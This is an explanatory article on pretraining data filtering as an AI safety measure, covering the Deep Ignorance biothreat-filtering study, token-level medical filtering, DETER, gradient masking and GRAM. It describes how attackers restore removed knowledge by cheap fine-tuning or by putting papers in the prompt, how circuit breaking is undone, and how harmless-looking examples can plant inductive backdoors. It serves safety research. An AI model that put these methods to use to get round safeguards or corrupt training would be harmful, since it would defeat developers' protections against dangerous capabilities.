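Newer models are better at combining stated facts without writing out their reasoning. Evans says the early experiments, from 2023, used a model much weaker at this than recent ones. He calls a series of 2025 posts by Ryan Greenblatt a notable update, and one of them reports that recent models can combine two or even three facts this way. These results concern facts stated in the training data, so they don't directly show that newer models are better at inferring facts from hints.

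*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests whether a model that has seen relations such as a < b and b < c only in training can infer that a < c. Models mostly did better than chance but did not reason consistently, even though the logic is simple. Earlier work found a "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A. The functions that GPT-3.5 inverted seem to be an exception. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model could use what it already knew about inverting functions, but would have no such knowledge to help it reverse an arbitrary link between two new names. Whether a model can infer a censored fact may therefore depend on whether the remaining hints are written as "A is B" or "B is A".

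Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on financial decisions that always favoured the risky option but never mentioned risk. Afterwards the model described itself as risk-loving. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with the city task because in both the model finds a pattern across many observations. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma. When they trained a model to play safe, the words closest to its steering vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. But when they trained Gemma to take risks only after a particular trigger, it learned to do so but failed to report that it had a trigger, and it did worse on those questions than the original model.

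*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published by Betley and colleagues in December 2025, examines broad conclusions that models draw from individually harmless examples. Evans lists it with the city task and especially recommends its experiments involving Hitler, US presidents and the Terminator. As the subtitle, "New ways to corrupt LLMs", suggests, someone who wanted a model to reach a particular conclusion could plant training examples that no reviewer would find objectionable.

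### What one document reveals

A filter that scores documents one at a time works when a single document contains the dangerous content. In the city and coin tasks, that content can only be inferred from many documents together, so the filter may find nothing to remove.

Suppose a developer wanted to hide that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and not 70%. A document recording one head favours 80% by odds of 8 to 7, and one recording a tail favours 70% by 3 to 2. If the flips are independent, the odds from all the documents multiply:

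odds for 80% over 70% = (8/7)^heads × (2/3)^tails

A thousand flips with 800 heads give odds of about 150 billion to one. Each document shifts the odds only slightly, and a fifth of them shift the odds in the wrong direction. A filter that judged each document by how much it revealed would therefore either keep all of them or delete every coin flip in the data.

Deleting most of the evidence may not be enough either. If the developer removed nine-tenths of the flips at random, leaving 80 heads and 20 tails, the odds would still be about 13 to 1. These figures are for an ideal observer, and the models in the experiment were much less efficient. Even after training on 1,500 examples for each coin, they put the chance of heads for an 80% coin at more than 90%. A filter that stops a weak learner could therefore fail against a better one, as with the image generators.

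Filtering by topic avoids part of this problem because it removes hints without having to identify them as hints. Deleting everything about coins also deletes the evidence about their bias. But the filter misses evidence that looks like it belongs to another subject. A standard laboratory protocol, for instance, may be part of ordinary biology and also narrow down a step in making a pathogen. Widening the filter to cover such protocols raises the same objection as removing high-school chemistry.

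A developer could instead test the trained model for censored facts. If the model knows one, a technique called influence functions can estimate which training documents contributed most to its answer. Evans reports that follow-up work has made the technique increasingly practical. The developer could then delete those documents and train again, perhaps several times, since other documents might support the same inference. This would be very expensive for a large model. The developer would also need to know which facts to ask about and to ask about them in enough different ways, because the models trained on coins gave direct answers that showed little of what they had learned.

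## Biological-threat text removed from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University released the paper *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They removed text related to biological threats from a large collection of web pages and papers, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and then tried several ways of bringing the missing knowledge back.

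The makers of WMDP had labelled 24,453 published papers as related to its biology questions and another 66,360 as general biology. O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove documents like those in the first group and keep documents like those in the second.

### A word list and a classifier

The filter began with a word list. To compile it, the researchers used an existing language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search 15,231 of the threat-related papers for technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text, and then to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Many name particular viruses or cell lines, but others are as broad as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

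A program then searched the training data for these terms. About 92% of the 410 million web documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 examples. These included papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, so that the classifier would recognise the same material in other forms. The classifier scored each passage from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed any document with a passage above 0.0105, a low threshold.

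The researchers built two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, which made up most of the training, but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. To keep the amount of science in the final stage about the same, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had approved.

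In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but when the test included web pages, more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. The classifier also made odd mistakes. Among a few randomly chosen documents that the weak filter had removed from the final stage, the researchers found a news item about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article on a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. They did not measure how much relevant text either filter missed in the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been very difficult.

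Filtering was cheap. Even the most thorough version, with the classifier at both stages, added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

### Training the models

O'Brien and colleagues' models all had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final stage. Half of the final stage was more web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer examples. The researchers repeated a little of the filtered models' remaining text so that these models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one.

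The final training stage contained more science than usual because the researchers wanted the unfiltered model to know enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference. They trained it only until it passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. The model is weak even for its size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger open-weight model, scores 72% on the same questions.

### Why one question format was not enough

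A score of 50% on this test is less impressive than it sounds. Random guessing gets 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when given the four options without the question. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing.

A filtered model could therefore score well above chance without knowing any of the biology. To address this, the researchers set aside the 405 guessable questions and reported results on the other 868. They also used a second format, called cloze, in which the model is given only the question, so it cannot compare the options and pick the one that looks most like an exam answer. The experimenter calculates how probable the model makes each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's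 choice. This format doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the researchers left those out, which reduced the set to 1,076.

The table gives the results. Guessing would score 25% on every row except the last.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
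| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| WMDP biology, cloze format | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Both filtered models score at or near chance in the cloze format. On the 868 harder multiple-choice questions, they still keep about half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. EleutherAI writes in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that the best filters bring WMDP scores to near chance, but this is true only of the cloze format.

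It is unclear which format is more accurate. The multiple-choice scores are probably too high, because the researchers removed only the questions that all three models had guessed, and the remaining 868 probably still contain some shortcuts. The cloze scores may be too low, because the format is hard even for models with more knowledge. Gemma-3 4B, another open-weight model, beats the unfiltered model by 8 points on the full multiple-choice test, yet the two are level on cloze. Partial knowledge could help a model reject two wrong options without making the right answer the most probable continuation. The filters probably removed between half and nearly all of the unfiltered model's knowledge of biological threats.

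The researchers also checked whether the filtered models were just worse at taking tests, since filtering might have removed some quiz-like documents along with the biology. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 100,000 practice questions from other subjects, and both gained about 2 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions. The gap between them did not change, so lack of practice does not explain it.

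### What the models did not work out

These results are evidence against the strongest version of the argument that capability survives filtering. The filtered models still trained on plenty of science and matched the unfiltered model closely on general knowledge. If they could have worked out the missing facts from ordinary biology, they should have scored above chance on cloze. Many WMDP questions ask about particular findings, such as which mutations appeared in a given experiment, that a model can hardly deduce from a textbook.

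A more capable model might deduce more of the removed material, but O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size. (Rathi and Radford's medical experiment varied size.) O'Brien and colleagues list the single size as a limitation, along with their use of a proxy for dangerous knowledge and of quiz questions to measure it. They also did not train their models as chat assistants or ask them to plan or solve practical problems, where the argument that knowledge survives filtering is strongest.

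The filters removed about one web document in twelve, and the removed documents that the researchers sampled included ordinary medical papers on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease. So the models had lost much of the surrounding subject as well as the proxy material. This fits Casper and colleagues' finding about whole fields of science, but the experiment doesn't show that a developer could remove a few dangerous facts, keep everything around them, and get the same result. The researchers also trained a model with a much looser classifier threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of web documents and 2.02% of the final stage. They left it out of their comparison of filters, although it would have been the most informative one for this question.

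Four filters combined the word list and the classifier in different ways across the two stages. The resulting models scored between 24.4% and 26.8% on the cloze questions and between 34.0% and 36.8% on the 868 multiple-choice questions. With about a thousand questions, chance can shift a score by a point or so, so these differences are too small to show which combination worked best. Reviewing flagged documents with a classifier seems to reduce effectiveness only slightly, and it lets a developer keep more text.

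Filtering also seems to have reduced general ability very little. The weak filter left MMLU almost unchanged, and the strong filter lowered it by less than 2 points. The weakly filtered model had a higher average than the unfiltered model, almost entirely because it scored 54% on one reading test, against the unfiltered model's 47%. There is no obvious reason why removing biology should help a model finish a story, so this may be an accident of training or an effect of the replacement documents. It is less clear how much researchers in neighbouring fields would lose. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately and saw only minor effects, but they left out virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP, and virology is the part a vaccine developer would care about most.

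### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

The researchers then simulated an attacker who has downloaded the model. They fine-tuned it on the papers that the WMDP questions came from, which should make those questions easier to answer. The fine-tuning ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, longer than any attack they found in earlier published work on open-weight models of at least a billion parameters.

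For comparison, they also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training. It adds a small number of parameters and trains them to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject, but not when it processes other text. A second version also trains the model to resist changes to this internal activity that are chosen to bring out the unwanted knowledge. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on cloze questions.

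Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of fine-tuning, and scores returned to the unfiltered model's level. Fine-tuning also improved the filtered models' scores, but according to EleutherAI's summary, they were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end. The researchers estimate that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training.

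Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which had evidently only hidden the knowledge, but it did not raise the filtered models' WMDP scores.

The ICLR version of *Deep Ignorance* adds an attack in which the researchers fine-tuned models on 80,000 documents that the filter had removed from the final training stage, choosing those the classifier had scored highest. For the same number of tokens, these documents restored less knowledge than the WMDP papers did, especially on the cloze test. The researchers note that an attacker with everything the filter removed would probably do better than one with only this sample.

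That comparison shows how much an attack's success depends on the quality of its data. It also suggests that most attackers couldn't restore as much as the main attack did, since few would have a set of papers matched to the test. But the researchers point out that other attacks could work better than theirs, so their results are a minimum for what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

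### The fifty-dollar estimate

The computation for the main attack costs very little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study of filtering in protein models, estimates that one full fine-tuning run costs about 50 dollars. The estimate is based on a report by O'Brien and colleagues that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues assume that this time covered four runs, that each run used nearly 10 processor-hours, and that a processor-hour costs 5 dollars. If each run had taken the full 17 hours, it would have cost about 170 dollars. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch took about 15,600 processor-hours on H100s, the predecessor of the H200.

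The two papers differ on how much performance this money recovers. Maiwald and colleagues report that up to 10,000 steps recover the lost performance, whereas in EleutherAI's summary the filtered models are still behind at the end. Both could be right if fine-tuning brought the filtered models up to the score that the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning, but not to the higher score that it reached after the same fine-tuning. Either way, any remaining gap is a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more, and that a few thousand extra steps would cost them very little.

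O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. Because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, they suggest that a good fine-tuning set might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. The comparison is rough, because the 200,000 dollars also paid for writing quiz questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. Material for a real weapon could be much harder to collect, because some of it may be unpublished and an amateur may not recognise what matters. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such data relates to what a model gains from it. The 50-dollar figure applies only to an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

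EleutherAI's summary distinguishes "tamper-resistant" from "tamper-robust" and says the researchers don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data. They hope it will be enough against people who have little data. Filtering should also keep a company from accidentally removing the safeguard when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless documents. But someone with the right papers, some technical skill and $50 could get past it.

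Even if fine-tuning fully restored the filtered model's knowledge, the model would be no better than the unfiltered one, which scored only 36% on the cloze test. The fine-tuning results are therefore more reassuring about this model than about a stronger one. An attacker would do better to download Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already scores higher than any of these models. Filtering can limit what attackers have only if the developers of other open-weight models of similar ability also filter their data.

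### Putting the missing text in the prompt

Fine-tuning is often unnecessary. To test whether a filtered model could use information supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert should be able to answer without help and a non-expert should find easy after reading the abstract. The researchers asked the filtered model each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract.

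Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, but when given the abstracts they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. This measures what Shumailov and colleagues called "ununlearning", at least for questions that a reader can answer from one paragraph. A small gap remained, and EleutherAI's summary suggests that the best performance may need both the abstract and some background knowledge, which the filtered models lacked.

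Each prompt in the test contained exactly the right abstract and nothing misleading, which made retrieval as easy as possible. The test shows that a model can still read about a subject removed from its training data, but not whether it could find the relevant papers, notice that two of them disagree, or turn them into a plan. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a search tool limits how much the model itself adds, since a person could use the same tool directly. That argument is fair for looking up single facts, but less convincing if the model can explain a hundred papers that the person couldn't follow.

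EleutherAI suggests in its summary that this weakness could be useful. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of dual-use biology only for users it trusts. A vaccine laboratory could then use the model for virology without the company having to maintain two models.

### Adding a second safeguard

Filtering alone did not stop the models from answering the biology questions when the prompt included the abstract, but filtering combined with circuit breaking did. The combination also held up better when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers, and when an attacker tampered with the model's internal activity. It may have helped slightly against fine-tuning.

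This pair of safeguards is useful for a company that keeps its model's parameters private, because users cannot remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning. On an open-weight model, an attacker can fine-tune first and then put the text in the prompt. None of the models the researchers tested withstood that sequence.

The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods. Claude rewrote the WMDP papers once with subtle errors that a layperson would miss and once as near-nonsense full of school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final stage of training, expecting them to make the knowledge harder to restore. The false documents made fine-tuning slightly less effective on multiple-choice questions, but they did not help on the other tests and often raised the filtered models' scores.

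O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with biology vocabulary, which helped them exploit patterns in the test. If so, a model's WMDP score can rise after it has read only wrong information about the subject. Fine-tuning on the real papers may then have restored scores partly through the same familiarity, and the models may have regained less usable knowledge than their scores indicate.

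### Knowledge and tendencies

In other experiments from 2025, filtering out harmful text helped less, or even did some harm. Maini and colleagues removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data of small language models, then trained the models to refuse bad requests. Some kinds of prompt got round the refusals more easily than they did in models trained on the harmful text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reported a similar result. Both research groups suspected that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

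O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models and measured whether they complied with harmful requests and how useful their answers were. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to a prompt full of examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked well on both models.

They explain the difference by separating knowledge from tendencies. Knowledge of a particular virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a filter that removes those documents removes the knowledge. Being rude, or going along with a bad request, needs no precise information. Deleting toxic pages removes many demonstrations of the behaviour, but a model can still insult someone with words it learned from harmless text, and an example or two in the prompt may be enough to trigger this. The same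 difference appeared in the image generators that Friedrich and colleagues trained, where a filter reduced nudity but not hate.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways that could also explain the results. Maini's models were a quarter of the size and had been through safety training, and the two filters used different methods to choose documents. A direct test would remove a body of facts from one copy of a dataset and a tendency from another, train models of the same size on each, and attack them in the same way.

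Some abilities fall between the two categories. Working out why an experiment failed takes precise facts, which a filter can remove, but also habits of reasoning that a model can learn from any science or from debugging code. A model that lacked only the facts could find many of them with a search engine and do the reasoning itself.

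## Medical text removed token by token, at growing model sizes

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without medical text, and found that filtering set larger models back further in medicine. If large models made up for missing data by generalising, filtering should have become less effective as models grew. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't test this because all their models were the same size.

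They chose medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. They tried to remove any knowledge that might be useful in a clinic, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and medical genetics, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy. Biology was the closest subject that the models were supposed to keep. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary web text did badly on medical tests.

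### Hiding words instead of deleting pages

Medical information is scattered across pages about other things. Only about 23% of the pages in the training data contained no medical tokens. A classifier that judged whole documents marked 18% of them as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes much non-medical text and still misses medical sentences elsewhere, much as OpenAI's filter missed French sentences quoted on English pages.

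Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, in two ways. In the sentence "They had to insert the catheter before the train reached Leeds", for example, the medical words are "insert the catheter". With loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence but isn't trained to predict those three words. It is still trained to predict the words that follow, using "insert the catheter" as context, so it may still learn something about catheters. Token removal masks the loss too, but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. The model then never sees "catheter", but it has to learn from an incomplete sentence.

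To compare these methods with document filtering, they trained 521-million-parameter models on data with 3% to 50% of all tokens removed. When both approaches reduced the models' performance in medicine equally, token filtering reduced their performance in biology less.

### How they labelled the tokens

Labelled tokens are harder to find than labelled documents, so Rathi and Radford produced their own labels with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. They used one that other researchers had built for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. One Claude model described each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. Rathi and Radford then dropped features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical ones.

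A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly. It also counted if it stood next to a medical token and at least one feature responded to it at all. They repeated the second rule until it added no more tokens, so that the label spread from "catheter" to the rest of its phrase.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire training set would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier was built on a pair of language models that read the text forwards and backwards. It needs both directions because the clue to whether a word like "virus" belongs to medicine or computer security may come later in the sentence. The classifier's labels differed from the autoencoder's on about 11% of tokens, and the autoencoder's labels also contained errors.

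### Effective compute slowdown

The main result concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical research papers, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. The effective compute slowdown is the ratio

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where C_filtered is the computation spent on training the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the computation that gives an unfiltered model the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown on medicine was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

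Rathi and Radford describe their models as compute-optimal, and their figures for a 61-million-parameter model imply about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 1.8 billion parameters would train on 36 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this would require about 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Because the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, computation grows with the square of model size. An unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation would therefore be smaller by a factor of √7,000, or about 84.

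| Model | Training operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 billion |
| Unfiltered equivalent after document filtering (30-fold) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | About 330 million |
| Smallest model in the comparison | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 61 million |
| Unfiltered equivalent after token removal (7,000-fold) | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | About 21 million |

The last row is well below the smallest model in the comparison. (Rathi and Radford also trained a 13-million-parameter model, but only as a weak classifier.) Their largest model used about 900 times as much computation as the smallest in the comparison, so any slowdown estimate above that depends on extending the trend for unfiltered models to smaller sizes. The trend could easily bend there, because a model that small would use most of its parameters to store its vocabulary. The 30-fold figure doesn't require this extrapolation.

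A moderate difference in loss can also produce an enormous slowdown, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If the loss of unfiltered models is proportional to C^−α, then

slowdown = (L_filtered / L_unfiltered)^(1/α)

where the two losses are those of a filtered model and an unfiltered model of the same size. Suppose α is 0.05, a figure invented for this example. A loss 19% above the unfiltered model's then gives a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 56% above it gives about 7,000. If α were 0.06, the same 56% would give only about 1,600. So the 7,000-fold figure means that a large filtered model predicts medical text about as badly as a tiny unfiltered one. It doesn't mean that the model has lost all but a 7,000th of its medical knowledge.

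The gap also widens partly because larger models train on more text. The unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 30 times as much medical text as the unfiltered 61-million-parameter one, while the filtered models saw only the medical text that the filter missed. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly. The 1.8-billion-parameter filtered model also trained on about 30 times as much biology and leftover medical text as the 61-million-parameter one, but this was not enough to keep up with the unfiltered model. Separating the effect of size from that of data would require training models of different sizes on the same text.

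### Exams and health questions

Loss may exaggerate the effect of loss masking, which interferes directly with learning to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on multiple-choice exams and open questions. (Their smaller models did too badly on the exams even without filtering.)

All the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and hardly changed scores on other subjects. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered model on the US exam and the medical part of MMLU, and equally well on the subjects they were meant to keep.

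For the open questions, Rathi and Radford took health questions that people often type into search engines and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers rarer, by a factor they give as 10 in one part of the paper and up to 20 in another. The answers were also three or four times less likely to be relevant or coherent. Document filtering had a milder effect.

When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three kinds of filtered model gave temperatures in degrees. One of the token-filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. These models did generalise from the remaining text, in which "cold" mostly refers to the weather, but the results were nonsense, as they often are with models this small. A more capable model might recognise that a weather report doesn't answer the question, but it still couldn't work out what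 a cold is from text about the weather.

Earlier work on toxic text had suggested that a model can't learn to refuse requests about material it has never seen. With medical text, this depended on how the text was filtered. After some training to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that a token-filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words in a question. That would also explain why such models were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, a distinction a developer would need in order to allow one and refuse the other.

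### Errors, weak labels and late starts

Since a few errors in a good filter do a lot of damage, Rathi and Radford studied how a developer might manage with poor labels. They trained a token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. When they used a weak token classifier to label data for a stronger one, the stronger one outperformed the weak one, but this didn't happen with document classifiers.

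This is encouraging for subjects where nobody has detailed labels. But the models that supplied the original labels here were far more capable than the models being trained. A company building the world's most capable model has no better model to supply the labels, and Rathi and Radford leave open how capable the labelling model would need to be.

Filtering also has to start early. When models trained on medical text for the first 40% of training and it was filtered out only after that, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than with filtering throughout. In the translation experiments, by contrast, an ability learned at the start had disappeared by the later checkpoints. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since 40% of training is a long time, but a developer can't rely on a model to forget what it read early on.

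### Fine-tuning medicine back in

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their filtered models on papers from PubMed until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with a model protected by RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which further trains a finished model so that forbidden text produces random internal activity. At 1.8 billion parameters, matching the unfiltered model took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal.

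That advantage for document filtering is small compared with the more than tenfold advantage over other safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two experiments measured recovery differently, one by how well a model predicts papers and the other by quiz scores.

Larger models also needed less medical text to recover, relative to the size of their pretraining. This was true of both filtering and RMU, though the relative amount fell faster with RMU. So although filtering became more effective with scale in one respect, it also became easier to undo by this measure.

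*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives absolute numbers for a similar series of models and presents a method meant to make recovery harder. The method removes medical documents as usual, but after every 50 steps of pretraining it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, adjusting the parameters to make that text less probable. This adds only about 2% to the training compute. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

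| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, overcoming DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning as overcoming document filtering. But document filtering took only about a hundred thousand tokens to overcome, roughly the length of a novel, and the attacker used them in two or three updates to the model. Relative to pretraining, the amount needed to overcome document filtering fell from about 0.006% at the smallest size to 0.0005% at the largest. Even the 2.09 million tokens for DETER were only 0.01% of what that model had trained on, and Glarou and Jaggi point out that fine-tuning overcame every method within their budget.

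In this experiment, the effect of token removal also lasted only about twice as long as that of document filtering, compared with nearly nine times as long in Rathi and Radford's. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi compared token removal with a stricter document filter, which removed a fifth of the data to catch 99% of medical documents. Their models were also smaller.

However, a model can get better at predicting medical papers without getting better at medicine. When the document-filtered model with 521 million parameters first caught up on PubMed papers, it answered medical questions no better than before the fine-tuning. It had probably learned what such papers look like, with their abstracts, methods and stock phrases. The numbers in the table therefore show how soon a model starts to write like a medical paper, and an attacker who wanted reliable answers would need more text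 than that.

The same distinction makes DETER's results somewhat less impressive. During a longer attack, its models remained worse at medical questions than models trained with document filtering, as intended, but by the end they were no worse than models trained with token removal. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once, and they weakened the suppression at the largest size to protect general ability. They suggest combining suppression with token filtering, which they haven't tried.

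### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Another approach leaves the unwanted text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small part of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a few of the network's components for the unwanted subject, or forget domain. Text labelled as belonging to that domain can change only the reserved part. For some of the text known to be harmless, the reserved part is switched off during training so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero.

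The advantage over filtering is that this method limits what the model learns from text the labeller missed. A missed document about biology tends to change the reserved part most, because that is where the model already stores what it knows about biology. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens in full. The proportion that leaked also fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though these are all very small models.

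They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Gradient masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did at the same level of general ability, but it added 5 or 6% to the cost of training. After gradient masking, the model had to train on 92 million tokens of biology articles to recover its biology knowledge, the same as after a strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Recovery took 85 million tokens after a weaker filter that removed only the biology articles, and 13 million after RMU.

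Those figures are hundreds of times higher than the ones for medicine, even though both experiments used small models. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on roughly 137 million tokens of biology articles, so catching up with it meant relearning much of Wikipedia's biology. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models had learned medicine from web pages, and an attacker's model trained on real research papers could soon predict such papers as well as they did. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the fastest settings for each attack. Recovery figures from different experiments therefore can't be compared directly.

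Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small removable module to every layer for each restricted subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a subject's module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as filtering the training data would have. With four modules, a company could offer 16 versions of one model and, for example, give virology only to a vetted laboratory. In a summary on LessWrong, Roland and colleagues report that GRAM removed the restricted subjects better than filtering did when they took the labels off half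 of the training data.

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models and filtered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the largest nearly three times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest model. The gap in virology between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening with size, as it did when Maiwald and colleagues stringently filtered protein models' training data. Larger filtered models regained less virology from fine-tuning. But Roland and colleagues gave models of every size the same half a million tokens, which was tiny compared with the largest models' pretraining, so this result may not contradict the finding that larger models need proportionally less text to recover.

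Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this work as preliminary and says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model. It also says that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including GRAM and filtering, can separate them cleanly.

The GRAM paper illustrates this with an early test on children's stories. The researchers set aside four of the 48 topics in a collection, including "a deadline or time limit" and "alien encounters", and trained a small model on the other 44 plus the stories about aliens. The model predicted stories about deadlines as well as the unfiltered model had 65% of the way through its training. That is a slowdown by a factor of only about 1.5, though the measure isn't quite the same as Rathi and Radford's. Stories about deadlines probably share most of their words and plots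 with other stories, so the model could learn much of what it needed from the 45 topics it saw. Medicine, by contrast, has thousands of words and facts that appear hardly anywhere else.

### Predicting text and reasoning at length

These experiments are strong evidence that models don't fill gaps in their training data just by getting bigger. Their implications are much less clear for models that write out thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

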